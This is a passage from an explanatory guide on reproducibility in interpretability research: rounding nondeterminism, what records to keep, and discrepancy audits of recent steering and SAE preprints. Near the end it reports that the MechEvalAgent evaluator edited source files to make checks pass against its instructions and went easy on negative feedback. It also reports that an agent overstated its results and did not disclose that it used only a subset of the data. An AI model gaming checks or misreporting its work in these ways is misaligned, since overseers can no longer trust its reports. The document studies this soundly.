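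$$(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, \qquad 256 + (1 + 1) = 258$$

GPUs usually keep more digits while they add, which makes the errors much smaller but doesn't remove them.

A GPU splits a long sum into parts, and the software often chooses the split according to the batch size, the number of prompts it is processing at once. Different splits can produce different rounding errors, which change the model's output probabilities. On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests, so the same question can get different answers at different times, even with greedy decoding. Fixing the seed doesn't prevent this, because the seed controls only the random draws.

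Most of these errors have no visible effect. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied, as in the example from Yuan and colleagues, because one changed token can alter everything after it. Suppose that rounding flips one token in 2,000. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens diverges somewhere is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{2000}\right)^n$$

This is 12% for a 250-token answer and 92% for a 5,000-token answer. The difference would explain why Yuan and colleagues saw accuracy vary more for a reasoning model than for ordinary chat models.

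Batch-invariant software adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. It tends to be slower, because the quickest way to split a sum for one prompt is rarely the quickest way for a hundred. Running the model in 32-bit precision makes near-ties less likely to flip, but it doubles the memory the weights use. Neither method guarantees identical text on another type of GPU or after a software update.

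Bal (2026), in the preprint *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, traced one such difference to its source. Bal trained small SAEs on a toy network, not a language model, with 22 known well-represented features, then counted how many the SAE had recovered and how many of those never became active when they should have. For a poorly trained SAE, the counts were 18 and 3 on Linux, and 19 and 4 on Windows. The code, the seeds and the version number of the main software library were the same, but the library's developers had used different compilers for Windows and Linux, and the two builds round differently in the last digit. One feature was close enough to the cut-offs for this to change both counts, while the continuous measurements agreed to four decimal places.

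Bal now makes two promises instead of one. In a single fixed Linux environment, anyone who runs the code should get result files with the same hashes as the published ones. In other environments, the numbers should agree to within one part in 10,000, and the sensitive counts to within 1. The second promise is necessary because changing one digit changes the whole hash, so a mismatch doesn't show how large the difference is. Bal's first attempt at matching hashes failed because each file included the time the run had taken. He also tests the check by corrupting a number and confirming that the check fails.

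### How much a reader can redo

Researchers often call their results reproducible without specifying what a reader would need to start from. Pinto distinguishes three such claims, and the table shows how each applies to the sycophancy experiment and to his own release.

| What a reader can do | In the sycophancy experiment | With Pinto's release |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the reported numbers from saved results | Divide 70 by 200 | Yes, for every number in the paper |
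| Regenerate the saved results from the rollouts | Count the 70 among the 200 scored answers | In part, since the full rollouts and activations are too large to publish |
| Regenerate the model's outputs | Put the 200 questions to the steered model again | No, since this requires running the models |

Recomputing a percentage from saved totals can't reveal a miscount. If the team recorded a count of 70 out of 200 when the true count was 80, the division still gives the reported 35%. Only someone with the 200 scored answers can find the error.

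Pinto publishes the rollouts for his main table, but without the text the models wrote. They keep every field his analysis uses, and he reports that they reproduce the fitted midpoints and intervals exactly. The paper refers readers to an appendix for the level that each file supports, but that appendix lists his registered designs instead. Another passage says that the fitted values come from data outside the code repository. The rollouts without text may be stored elsewhere, but readers have to search for them to find out.

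A team doesn't have to publish data that readers can easily regenerate. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data with 256 known features, and none recovered the full set. The release includes the results, a master seed and hashes of the data. Readers can regenerate the data from the seed and check it against the hashes, which takes fewer resources than downloading large files and is just as reliable.

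The trained SAEs, by contrast, are slow to recreate, because each group of 20 took between 10 and 17.5 hours to train on a GPU. Plascencia promises saved copies of all 200 SAEs in one paragraph of the preprint but lists copies for only six of the ten groups in the next. If the list is right, a reader who wants to inspect the other 80 SAEs has to retrain them, which would take about 41 hours. Those 80 make up four of the five groups used to test what happens when one feature appears only alongside another, which is the question the experiment was designed to answer.

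Duan's paper on steering with SAE features provides much of what a reader needs to rerun its experiments. It names the models, SAE releases, layers and text dataset, and for three of the four models it lists the index number of each feature in the main comparisons. The settings tables for those three models omit numerical precision and software versions.

Recomputing a statistical test also requires a value for every feature. Duan names the data file behind many of the appendix tables, but the file for the main statistical tests appears to contain only one row per comparison. The paper also reports two different rates for the same group of GPT-2 features at a dose of 1. The group disturbs other features at a rate of 3.49 per unit of effect in the main results, but 1.71 in a later test at several doses. The later test may have used different texts or counted fewer of the other features. Records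 for individual features and texts would show why the rates differ.

Automatic checks don't cover everything in a paper. According to Bal's abstract, up to 77% of the features that pass the recovery threshold never become active. That figure comes from older runs outside the hash-checked pipeline, where 17 of 22 features never became active, and most of those 22 had not passed the threshold. In the hash-checked results, the figure for the poorly trained SAE is 3 of 18, or 17%. A hash check can show that the files are unchanged, but someone still has to compare the paper's claims with them.

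### What to store and what to regenerate

Teams sometimes publish no records because the activations are too large, although the text would fit in an email. Suppose the sycophancy experiment produced 400 answers of 250 tokens each, or 100,000 tokens in total. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, at 2 bytes per number, saving every activation takes

$$100{,}000 \times 32 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 26 \text{ GB}$$

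The text takes about 0.4 MB, at roughly 4 bytes per token. Saving all the logits takes as much space as saving the activations, another 26 GB, because a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens produces 128,000 logits at each position. Saving only the logits of the two answer letters takes almost no space.

The stored text also makes the activations easy to regenerate. A reader can feed each saved answer back through the model, adding the steering vector at the same positions, and record the activations in one pass. The tokens are already fixed, so the text can't diverge. The regenerated activations will differ from the originals only by small rounding errors, as long as the reader has the right model, vector and settings.

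A sensible policy is therefore to store all text, scores and settings, and to regenerate most activations. A few small files of activations are still worth keeping:

- The steering vector takes up 16 KB in 32-bit precision. A team should always publish it, because a reader who builds it again may end up with a slightly different one.
- The activations used to build the vector take up about 5 MB for 300 contrast pairs at one layer. With them, a reader can check the averaging and the sign.
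- The activations of ten complete answers at the steered layer take up about 20 MB. A reader who regenerates them and gets something very different has probably loaded the wrong model or steered at the wrong layer.

If a result depends on whether values fall just above or below a threshold, as in Bal's counts, small rounding errors can change it, so the team should also keep the activations that determine the result. The team should do the same if readers will not be able to run the model or if its developer may withdraw it.

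### Existing log formats

Researchers can use an existing file format for most of this. Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute for testing language models, writes a log for each run. The log contains the model's name, the generation settings, the version of the code and whether the run finished, failed or was cancelled. For each question, it contains the input, the messages, the output and the scores. If another model graded the answers, the log also includes its reply, so a reader can check whether the software interpreted the reply correctly.

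The format was designed for testing models rather than changing their activations, so it has no standard fields for a steering vector, its hash, the layer, the token positions or the dose. Researchers can add these as free-form metadata, but one team may write "layer 15" for what another calls "layer 16", and one may give the dose before normalisation and another after it. Software can't reliably compare logs from different teams until the teams agree on these details. The log also contains the settings that the script passed on, but these don't prove that the vector reached the model, so recording the measured change to the activation would be useful too.

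A plain text file with one entry per line also works, and anyone can read it without special software. Pinto used his stored records to confirm that all 137,600 rollouts in his main experiment used greedy decoding. A check like this takes a few lines of code if every entry has the same fields, but is nearly impossible if the settings are scattered across file names and notebooks.

### Reasons to keep records private

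Harmful text is the most common difficulty in steering research, because a popular experiment is to stop a model from refusing. More than half of the data in Pinto's rollouts is answers from models he had steered away from refusal, so he withholds the text. Readers can still refit his curves from the scores, but they can't judge whether an answer counted as a refusal was one, and the whole analysis depends on those scores.

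An outside reviewer could recover part of this by reading a random sample of the withheld answers under an agreement and publishing how often their own judgments match the scores. If Pinto publishes a hash of each answer beforehand, the reviewer can confirm that these are the answers he scored. Pinto could probably also release the text from models that he steered towards refusal, which should be much less dangerous.

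Withholding the answers an openly available model generated offers only limited protection, since anyone with the model and the vector can produce similar ones, but it does avoid publishing thousands of ready-made answers. The case for withholding the scores and settings is much weaker, because they wouldn't help anyone do harm.

Privacy is a problem when the prompts come from real conversations. Removing names after the experiment changes the tokens, and therefore the activations and possibly the answers. A reader can still tally the scores again, but a rerun on the edited prompts is a different experiment. Replacing the names before the experiment is better, because the published prompts are then exactly the ones the model received.

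A company that studies its own closed model usually won't release the weights, so outsiders can't regenerate the outputs and the stored ones are the only evidence they can examine. The company can publish the prompts, answers, scores and doses without revealing the weights. It can also run the same code on an open model and release the complete records, which would at least let outsiders look for mistakes in the method.

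## Checking reported numbers against the record

A team can keep good records and still publish a number that doesn't match them, like the 77% in Bal's abstract. A discrepancy audit is a systematic search for such mismatches. Other people can do one if the records are public, but authors are best placed to, because they know where every file is and can correct the paper before anyone relies on it.

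### Four comparisons

An audit compares the paper, the records, the code and the registered plan. The table shows what each comparison might reveal in the invented sycophancy experiment.

| Comparison | Possible finding |
|---|---|
| Paper with records | The paper reports 35%, but 74 of the 200 stored answers are sycophantic |
| Paper with code | The paper says that steering starts after the prompt, but the script steers the prompt too |
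| Plan with what the team ran | The plan fixed 200 test questions, but the run covers 180 |
| Records with each other | Two runs with different random seeds contain identical answers |

Comparing the paper with the records can't reveal a mistake that affects both, such as a script that adds the steering vector twice. Finding that mistake requires comparing the code with the paper's description.

In *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) found that their code did not match their plan. Their preprint is about image classifiers rather than language models, but it documents its corrections in detail. The team asked whether a network's routing signals, which reflect how it weights its parts while processing an image, help predict its errors. As a control, they replaced the real record of right and wrong answers with artificial labels generated only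 from the network's confidence, so that the routing signals could add no information.

The protocol described this control as exact, but the code divided the images into five groups and fitted a slightly different formula for each. Images 4654 and 6709 had identical outputs but belonged to different groups, so they had different probabilities of getting the label "correct". The labels therefore depended on the group as well as the outputs. The team built a new control with one formula per network and moved the old results to an appendix.

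### Checks that need only the paper

A reported success rate can be checked against the number of trials. A rate of 0.47 is impossible with 20 trials, because the rate must be a multiple of 0.05, but it is possible with 30, because 14/30 rounds to 0.47. Nick Brown and James Heathers introduced this check in psychology as the GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means).

In general, a rate $r$ printed to two decimal places is possible with $n$ trials only if there is a whole number between

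$$n\,(r - 0.005) \quad \text{and} \quad n\,(r + 0.005)$$

A rate reported as 0.47 after rounding lies between 0.465 and 0.475. For 20 trials, that means a count between 9.3 and 9.5, which contains no whole number. For 30 trials, the range is 13.95 to 14.25, so a count of 14 is possible. With 100 or more trials, the test can't detect errors because every two-decimal rate is possible. If the rate is given as a percentage with one decimal place, the test works for up to almost 1,000 trials.

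The test finds an error in a preprint by Li and Li (2026), *When Does Correction Become Repair?* They steer models that are about to choose the wrong action, such as calling an external tool when they should decline a request. A small classifier decides when to steer, and it sometimes triggers steering when the model's decision was already correct. The main text reports that in Qwen3-4B, steering made 5.7% of these correct decisions wrong. According to the appendix, 50 correct decisions were steered, so the rate must be a multiple of 2%. Both the appendix and a figure caption give the count as 1 of 50, or 2%.

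The main text also says that steering broke 1.3% of all the correct decisions. This is impossible too, because there were 214 correct decisions and no whole number out of 214 rounds to 1.3%. The correct figure is 1 of 214, or 0.5%. The wrong figures may come from another run or an earlier draft. They don't affect the verdict on Qwen3-4B, which depended on other results. But the main text uses the 5.7% as an example of serious damage hidden by a low overall rate, and the correct figure of 2% is below the study's own limit of 5%.

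Another check applies to pooled averages, which must equal the average of their parts when each part is weighted by its number of cases. Suppose the 200 sycophancy questions consist of 120 about science and 80 about politics, and the steered model gives sycophantic answers to 30% of the science questions and 42.5% of the political ones. The pooled rate is then

$$\frac{120 \times 0.30 + 80 \times 0.425}{200} = \frac{36 + 34}{200} = 0.35$$

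If the paper reported 36%, the team had probably averaged the two percentages without weighting them, which gives 36.25%.

The figures in Shkolnikov's preprint *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) pass this check. Models play a stock trader who has acted on a secret tip, and Shkolnikov measures how strongly they prefer to conceal it from a manager. For Gemma, this preference was 33 percentage points stronger when the manager didn't already know about the tip. The effect was 59 points for positively phrased questions and 8 points for negatively phrased ones. With three questions of each kind, the average should be 33.5, and rounding can explain the difference. For Qwen, the corresponding effects were 25 points and 1 point, which average to the reported 13. Shkolnikov warns against quoting either model's average alone, because the effect depends so heavily on the phrasing.

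An odd-looking number may also be right. Liang and colleagues report 308 false alarms in 600 tests for one comparison and 308 in 1,920 tests for another. The repeated number appears to be a coincidence rather than a copying error, since a table breaks the second 308 down into 295 and 13.

### From a printed number back to its source

A full audit needs the records as well as the paper:

1. List every number and claim, including those in the abstract and captions.
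2. Link each one to a results file and to the script that produced it.
3. Recompute it from the most detailed records available.
4. Compare the two values, using a tolerance set in advance.
5. Trace each mismatch to its cause.
6. Decide whether a conclusion changes.
7. Publish the correction beside the old value, with the reason.

Suppose the sycophancy paper's abstract reports that steering reduced sycophantic answers to 33%, while its table reports 35%. The stored scores show 70 sycophantic answers out of 200, so the table is right. The abstract's figure comes from an older results file, with 66 out of 200, created before the team fixed a bug in how its script read the judge's replies. The pre-registered threshold was a drop of at least 10 percentage points from 60%. Both values meet it, so the conclusion stands. The correction should give both numbers and mention the bug.

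The list should include claims without numbers, and claims about how many cases exist. Li and Li write that five settings allow a comparison of steering with and without the router, and that the router improved the net result in three of them. But they report a sixth comparison, for Qwen3-4B, in another appendix. Steering corrected 37 decisions in the targeted category both with and without the router, but it broke 1 with the router and 6 without it. The router therefore improved the net result in four of six settings. This slightly strengthens the case for the router, but Li and Li's main point that it doesn't always help still holds.

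Each link should also identify the denominator. Shkolnikov reports that about one in five sampled answers was false, but this covers only cases where the sampling settings allowed a false answer. These were 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. If every case counted equally and the one-in-five rate held for both models, about 5% of all answers would be false for Gemma and about 1% for Qwen.

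Li and Li publish a table that links each main result to a folder and shows whether records of individual decisions survive. For their older experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, only totals remain. A reader can confirm that 92 corrections minus 13 new errors makes a net gain of 79, but can't find out how many other wrong decisions steering changed into different wrong decisions. Shkolnikov's repository has a similar map from results to files.

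Li and Li also warn that anyone who downloads their repository without the right tool gets placeholders of about 132 bytes in place of the large files, which are stored separately. Software reads these placeholders as empty files instead of reporting an error, so an auditor might conclude that the records are missing. Checking file sizes first can prevent this mistake.

### How close is close enough?

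A recomputed count should match exactly, and a recomputed percentage should match after rounding. A reported 35% matches a recomputed 35.4% but not 35.6%. For longer calculations, the team should set the tolerance before seeing any differences, or it may be tempted to widen the tolerance until everything passes. Liang and colleagues allowed a difference of at most $10^{-12}$ when they recomputed 28 stored results, and found no differences.

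A tight tolerance can also show that a reconstruction is right. Luo and colleagues needed to rebuild the 320 null directions they had made by scrambling labels. A wrong seed would have produced different vectors that looked just as plausible. The original records contained a length for each intervention, and the rebuilt lengths matched all 320 to within about one part in $10^{16}$, the limit of double-precision arithmetic.

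Numbers produced by random resampling need a looser tolerance. Li and Li estimated uncertainty with a bootstrap, drawing a new sample from the same cases 10,000 times and recalculating the result each time. For Gemma, they looked at the decisions that steering moved off the wrong action and measured the share that landed on the right one. Their first lower limit for this share was 0.4400 and the corrected one is 0.4444, a larger gap than the captions had allowed for. This is probably because each sample contained only about 27 such decisions, so the share could take only certain values. The old limit equals 11/25 and the new one equals 12/27, so a slightly different set of random draws could move the limit from one to the other.

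An audit should also check that the records are complete and ask for an explanation of any missing entries. In the positive-control study by Luo and colleagues, the log for each combination of model and behaviour contains 2,999 successful entries, with no duplicates. This matches the expected total of 999 null directions in each of three families, plus the real vector and its reverse.

### What caused the mismatch

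Several kinds of error can lead to the same wrong number, and the evidence that separates them is mostly in old files.

| Cause | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Typing error | The records and the rest of the paper agree on a different value, often with two digits swapped |
| Stale number | An older version of the results gives exactly the printed value |
| Faulty analysis | The script gives the printed value, but a correct calculation from the same records doesn't |
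| Selective reporting | The printed value is correct, but the log or plan contains other runs or outcomes that the paper omits |
| Fabrication | No version of the data or code gives the printed value, or the records contain patterns that a real run could not produce |

Earlier cases fit some of these descriptions. Fafuła's date, given as a Saturday but actually a Sunday, was a typing error, and Bal's 77% was an outdated number. The inflated TruthfulQA score for DoLa came from a faulty analysis.

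Fabrication is the hardest to establish, because a missing file or even an impossible record can have an innocent cause. Liang and colleagues found that the weights from one supposedly separate training run were byte-for-byte identical to those of a network with a different routing design. Separate training runs would almost never end with the same weights, so the same network was being used as both. Someone could do this deliberately to fill a gap in the data, but a script that saves or loads the wrong file would leave the same evidence. The team removed the duplicate and trained a replacement. Comparing the hashes of all the weights files is enough to find such a duplicate.

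The team also found that three files of stored routing signals had been overwritten. They could regenerate the signals and check them against separate evaluation records only because the trained networks still existed.

### Which corrections changed a conclusion?

Li and Li publish a list of values that later audits corrected. To pass their test, a model had to meet ten registered conditions. One was that, among decisions that steering moved off the wrong action, the 95% interval for the share that landed on the right one had to be entirely above 0.5.

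| Quantity | Old value | Corrected value | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval for Qwen3-4B | 0.4561 to 0.6984 | 0.4559 to 0.6970 | None; both start below 0.5 |
| Lower limit for Gemma | 0.4400 | 0.4444 | None; both are below 0.5 |
| Correct decisions that steering broke in Phi-3.5 | 52 of 264 | 52 of 93 | The rate rises from 20% to 56% |
| Status of Qwen3-4B and Gemma | Admitted at "Level-1" | Declined | The status reverses |

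Li and Li say that no verdict changed. This is true of the official verdicts, which are in files that the audit did not change. The wrong status was in an index that summarised those files, so anyone who relied on the index would have thought that three models had passed the registered test, when only Qwen3-8B had.

The Phi-3.5 records had a field for the type of error the router assigned to a decision and a separate rule for whether the router fired. The earlier calculation used the field instead of the rule, so it counted all 264 correct decisions as steered. The router had actually steered 93 of them and broken more than half of those. The share broken exceeds the 5% limit that Li and Li later adopted whether it is calculated over 264 decisions or 93, but the rate over 93 makes the intervention look much riskier.

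Another table listed results from several layers of Qwen2.5-7B under the heading "Phi-3.5". The machine-readable index and the name of the source file both identified the model as Qwen, so Li and Li treat the heading as a formatting error. No verdict depended on it, but a replicator could have spent days steering the wrong model. In the corrected account, it is still unclear which layer produced the gain of 46 decisions. One passage places it at layer 20, while another pairs it with a vector length that belongs to layer 22.

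In an interim reading, Liang and colleagues classified one of 22 families of networks as showing that routing contains information beyond the network's confidence. This would have been their only positive finding of its kind. The registered rule required routing to beat three comparisons, but shuffled routing was the only one it had clearly beaten in all three training runs. It had not succeeded against the predictor without routing in any run. The team reversed the classification, making the final count 0 of 22.

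They also found a mistake in a control that shuffled the routing signals 20 times. The code had averaged the 20 predictions and then scored the average. The score was log loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that a predictor gives to what actually happened, so lower is better. Suppose two predictions give it 0.9 and 0.5. Scored separately, they have an average loss of

$$\frac{-\log 0.9 - \log 0.5}{2} \approx 0.40$$

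but their average, 0.7, has a loss of only 0.36. Averaging first therefore made the control look better than any typical shuffle, which put real routing at a disadvantage. The team ran the analysis again and scored each shuffle separately. The classification of the 22 families didn't depend on this analysis.

Checking the random seeds revealed a more subtle problem. The seed for some of the controls was

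$$700{,}000 + 1{,}000 \times \text{network} + 7 \times \text{view} + \text{repetition}$$

where the view is the set of outputs under test. For the first network, numbered 0, view 0 with repetition 7 and view 1 with repetition 0 both give 700,007. In one set of tests, between two and four records shared each of 558 seeds, so their supposedly separate random controls were the same.

The old and new versions of the artificial-label control also used the same random reassignments of routing in their main statistical test. The team confirmed this by recomputing one large table of reassignments and comparing its hash with the stored one. The two versions' similar results therefore no longer count as independent confirmation.

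An ambiguous plan can also affect the count. Liang and colleagues' plan required some findings to appear in "2-of-3" training runs, but one family had five runs, and they kept the minimum at two. Requiring a majority would have reduced the number of positive results on the real data from 12 to 10, although the same five families would still have had at least one. Reporting the result under both readings, as in this case, is a good way to show whether an ambiguity matters.

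Sometimes an audit leads a researcher to withdraw the interpretation of a number without changing the number. Shkolnikov varied whether concealing the tip would protect the trader's gains or forfeit them. He also asked the models control questions, such as whether naming the source would make the trader lose its gains. The answers fell below his standard in the conditions he needed for the comparison, so he doesn't interpret the results as a response to the payoff.

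In a later experiment, he let the models reason before he measured their preference between answers. In about 87% of cases, the reasoning had already stated the answer, so the measurement partly reflected whether the model stuck to that answer. He then cut off the reasoning before the first sentence that committed to an answer and measured again. The new results were better evidence for the same conclusion. Telling a model to conceal the source still increased its preference for concealment by 36 points for Gemma and 29 for Qwen, compared with giving it only a motive.

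### Errors that match the record

An audit can't find a run that nobody logged, because the paper, the records and the code can all agree without it. A complete log of the planned runs, like the one Luo and colleagues kept, shows that none of the planned runs is missing, but it can't rule out other runs that weren't logged.

Records can also be wrong. When Liang and colleagues checked whether longer random sampling would change their p-values, their program ran 100 rounds but recorded the setting as 50. It also used the wrong random seeds for three of the four views. In the first version, 6 of 16 p-values moved by more than the protocol allowed, and in the corrected version 9 did. The check failed both times, so the conclusion was the same, but a reader who trusted the recorded setting would have thought the number of rounds had not been changed.

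Li and Li got different results from two runs, and their records can't explain why. When they reran the same code on Phi-3.5 with the same seed and configuration, the router fired on 243 decisions instead of 293, and steering broke 44 correct decisions instead of 52. Rounding alone seems unlikely to account for such a large difference. They report both runs and conclude only that steering does some damage, which is as much as the evidence supports.

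A registered rule may also be uninformative even when the team follows it exactly. For Qwen3-8B, steering broke none of 211 correct decisions, and the upper limit of a bootstrap interval had to be at most 5%. But every new sample drawn from 211 zeros also contains only zeros, so the limit was 0% and the model could not fail. The usual exact upper limit for zero failures in $n$ cases, at 95% confidence, is

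$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

which is 1.4% for 211 cases. The model passes with this method too. However, the router had fired on only 6 of the 211. For 6 cases the limit is 39%, so the study shows very little about how safe steering is for the correct decisions it touches. Li and Li point out both problems themselves.

The main finding of Liang and colleagues shows that a result can match its records and still mislead. They ran 600 tests with artificial labels, where routing could add nothing, yet a standard analysis indicated that it improved predictions in 308 of them. The software trained two small predictors, one with routing and one without, and kept the version of each with the best accuracy on validation data. The team then compared the two by log loss, which depends on the exact probabilities, so equally accurate versions can have very different log losses.

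In a follow-up with 120 tests, the software chose a version of the predictor without routing from the 18th pass through the training data on average, although its log loss was best around the 56th. This early choice was the main reason that predictor looked worse. Choosing both predictors by log loss, from the same training runs, reduced the false findings from 50 of 120 to none. In a separate implementation that kept the original way of choosing, random numbers used in place of the routing signals still seemed to help in 80 of 120 tests. Recomputing the original 308 gains from the records would not have revealed this problem, because all of them would have matched.

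## Outside checks: re-analysis, automated evaluators and replication programmes

Authors who check a paper against its records can only question the choices they know they made. An outsider may notice a choice that a whole field makes out of habit, and can use models and SAEs that others have released to test how it affects results.

### The token at which a feature is measured

Researchers often test whether an SAE feature matters by ablating it, which means subtracting its contribution from the activation. If the feature has direction $d$ and is active with strength $a$, the new activation is

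$$h' = h - a\,d$$

and the effect is the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after. A feature is usually active on many tokens, so the researcher has to choose where to measure. The convention is to choose the token on which the feature is most active.

Noël (2026), in the August preprint *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that the convention of measuring a feature where it is most active makes the place of measurement depend on the SAE. Suppose two SAEs both have a coffee feature. In the first, it is most active on "espresso", and ablating it there gives a divergence of 0.8. In the second, it is most active on "latte", in a different sentence, and ablating it there gives 0.2. The feature seems to matter four times as much in the first SAE, but measuring both on "latte" might have given 0.2 each time.

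Noël checked how often different SAEs give the same token for similar features. He took six SAEs for the same layer from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google released for its Gemma models, and matched features that point in similar directions. Depending on the pair of SAEs, both gave the same token for 30% to 48% of the matched features. Among features with almost identical directions, agreement reached only 60%.

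The released SAEs differ in several ways at once, so Noël also trained six small ones from the same starting weights, changing one training choice at a time. A given feature, such as feature 50, therefore starts as the same direction in all six. He then estimated how much of the variance in the measured effects came from particular features having different effects in different SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, this share was 7.6% when he measured each SAE on tokens selected using that SAE, and indistinguishable from zero when he measured all six on the same tokens. On Gemma 3 1B, it fell from 11.9% to 2.4%. A second rule for choosing the shared tokens again gave zero for Gemma 2 but 6.3% for Gemma 3, so using shared tokens corrects the problem less clearly on Gemma 3.

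Disagreement between SAEs was already a fairly small part of the variation. The choice of token has a much larger effect on a single reported number. In an earlier breakdown for Gemma 2, differences between tokens for the same feature in the same SAE accounted for 67% of the variance. Noël could not predict these differences from the token's position in the text or from how active the feature was.

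Another unreported choice that can reverse a result is whether to divide each effect by the size of the change to the activation. Noël compared the rarest features of a trained SAE with similar features of an untrained one. By raw KL divergence, the trained features had 0.68 times the effect of the untrained ones. After he divided each effect by the size of the change, the same features had 1.69 times the effect. Both confidence intervals excluded 1.

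Noël then looked at how five published papers that ablate single features describe these choices. He concludes that none reports the position of the measurement, although his own table notes that Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* used one curated token. He cautions that he could see only what the papers report. He expects that some researchers applied controls without describing them, and a reader can't tell an undescribed control from a missing one. In an earlier draft, he used the most active token himself without mentioning it. He concluded there that causal importance is not a property of a feature, but withdrew the claim after measuring at shared tokens.

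An outsider can also find a discrepancy without being able to explain it. Noël rebuilt a detector that Cho and colleagues had designed to find features tied to a single token, and his version found less than half the proportion they had reported. The cause could be a mistake on either side or a detail missing from the description. Noël found no grounds to contest their main result.

AI agents read the five papers and wrote and ran the code for this re-analysis. Noël checked the methods against the originals and takes responsibility for the claims. He tested only Gemma models, but anyone with two SAEs for another model can repeat the first comparison in an afternoon.

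### An evaluator that runs the code

Few reviewers have time for a re-analysis like Noël's. In a February 2026 preprint, *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues tried to automate part of the work. Their system, MechEvalAgent, uses AI agents to evaluate interpretability studies by running the code as well as reading the report. They tested it on 30 research outputs: ten attempts by AI agents to replicate published findings; ten investigations by AI agents of open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm; and the public repositories of ten papers by human researchers, including the original work on function vectors.

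MechEvalAgent answers a list of yes-or-no questions in three groups:

- **Coherence:** Do the conclusions match the results? Does the code follow the plan? Do the main results come with a measure of uncertainty?
- **Reproducibility:** Does each block of code run and compute what it should? A fresh agent then repeats the experiment from the plan and code without seeing the report, and another agent compares the two sets of results, allowing a difference of 5%.
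- **Generalisation:** Does the finding hold on another model or on new data? The agent gets up to three attempts to find a suitable model or dataset, and one working example is enough to pass.

Three of the authors evaluated the same outputs as MechEvalAgent, using the same questions. They identified 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 that they had not listed. Its answers agreed with theirs more than 80% of the time. Agreement fell to about 45% for two restricted versions, one that was given only the report and one that could read the code but not run it. MechEvalAgent found at least one reproducibility failure in over 90% of the projects and at least one coherence failure in 80%.

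Some of these failures are serious. In one replication, the agent claimed that the results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, although the proposed circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. In the project on how models handle unanswerable questions, ablating the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components. The human reviewer had written only that the justification was insufficient. One of the human repositories, for a paper on erasing concepts from models, lacked the code for two reported experiments.

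Running and reading the code also corrected a human reviewer's mistake. The reviewer had criticised one project for switching to GPT-2 Medium without giving a reason, but the code switched only if the first model failed to load. In another case, a reviewer noticed, but MechEvalAgent missed, that a neuron's reported support of +0.13 came from a single translation task instead of the average over all tasks.

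One of MechEvalAgent's findings shows why the word "failure" needs care. An agent had replicated a study of how GPT-2 completes three-letter acronyms and reported a correlation of 0.66 between the logits of its circuit and those of the full model. MechEvalAgent repeated the experiment three times and got 0.72 each time. The original agent had used only the first 20 examples without reporting this, while MechEvalAgent used the whole dataset, as the instructions required.

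The difference between 0.66 and 0.72 exceeds the 5% tolerance, but it is weak evidence about the circuit. If 0.66 is an ordinary correlation across 20 examples, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.85, which includes 0.72. The real fault is the undisclosed use of 20 examples, which a reader could not have found from the report.

### What the headline figures measure

Bai and colleagues ran every evaluation three times and counted a check as failed if any of the three runs failed it. This rule makes failures look more common. Suppose that MechEvalAgent wrongly fails a sound project 2% of the time on each check, independently. Ten reproducibility checks apply to every project, so with three runs the probability of at least one wrong failure is

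$$1 - 0.98^{30} \approx 45\%$$

Almost half of flawless projects would then count as having a reproducibility failure. The runs mostly agreed with each other, so the true share may be smaller. When the team counted only failures that appeared in at least two runs, more checks passed and agreement with the human reviewers rose to 89.4%.

A reproducibility failure doesn't necessarily cast doubt on a finding. Many failures came from missing packages, models that would not load, or arrays of the wrong shape, and in the projects written by agents, a later block of code often fixed the error. Another check fails a project for repeating the same code instead of writing a reusable function, and the humans and MechEvalAgent agreed on this check in only 30% to 40% of cases. The figure of over 90% is therefore evidence that research code is hard to run and often untidy, not that nine in ten interpretability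 findings are wrong.

The system found 67 of the 87 failures that humans identified, or 77%. This is better evidence that it works than the agreement figure, which includes every check that both sides passed. The checklist produces roughly 600 answers across the 30 projects. If the 87 failures are failed checks, an evaluator that passed everything would have agreed with the humans about 85% of the time without finding any failures.

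The restricted versions marked far too many checks as failed. An agent that can't run code has no good way to tell whether the code runs, and these agents tended to answer "no". So the fall to 45% also doesn't show that reading a paper is useless.

It's also unclear how many problems the humans missed. The main text gives 51, but an appendix gives per-project averages of 1.57 coherence issues, 2.83 reproducibility issues and 0.17 generalisation issues that only MechEvalAgent found. That adds up to 4.57 per project, or about 137 over 30 projects. The appendix may count issues differently, but the preprint doesn't explain the gap.

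Nobody outside the project has judged whether those extra problems are real. The three reviewers co-wrote the preprint, and only one of them examined each output, so there is no measure of how often two humans would agree. They rated MechEvalAgent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5 on average. But some of the "missed" problems, such as the copied code, are things the reviewer saw and didn't consider a fault.

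The evaluator needs supervision too. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the source files to make a check pass, although its instructions forbade edits. The team restricted its access to the files and tracked every change. They also noticed that it tended to avoid giving negative feedback and used ambiguous checklist wording as a reason to pass. Counting any failed run as a failure partly offsets this leniency.

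Even so, the system is fast enough to be useful. Human reviewers needed an average of 2.2 hours per project, and 3.35 hours for the human-written repositories. MechEvalAgent took under 30 minutes for most agent-written projects and about an hour for the human-written ones. It seems worth running as a first pass to give a human reviewer a list of places to look. A clean result is much less informative, partly because the generalisation checks require only one success.

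### Finding mismatches between paper and code

*SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026), a peer-reviewed paper, tests language models on the narrower task of comparing a paper with its code. It uses 92 real mismatches, drawn from reproducibility studies and complaints users posted in code repositories, and 543 artificial ones planted by a language model. In one real case, a paper describes scaling and shifting a layer's values by two learned quantities, but the code first squeezes both quantities into the range from 0 to 1.

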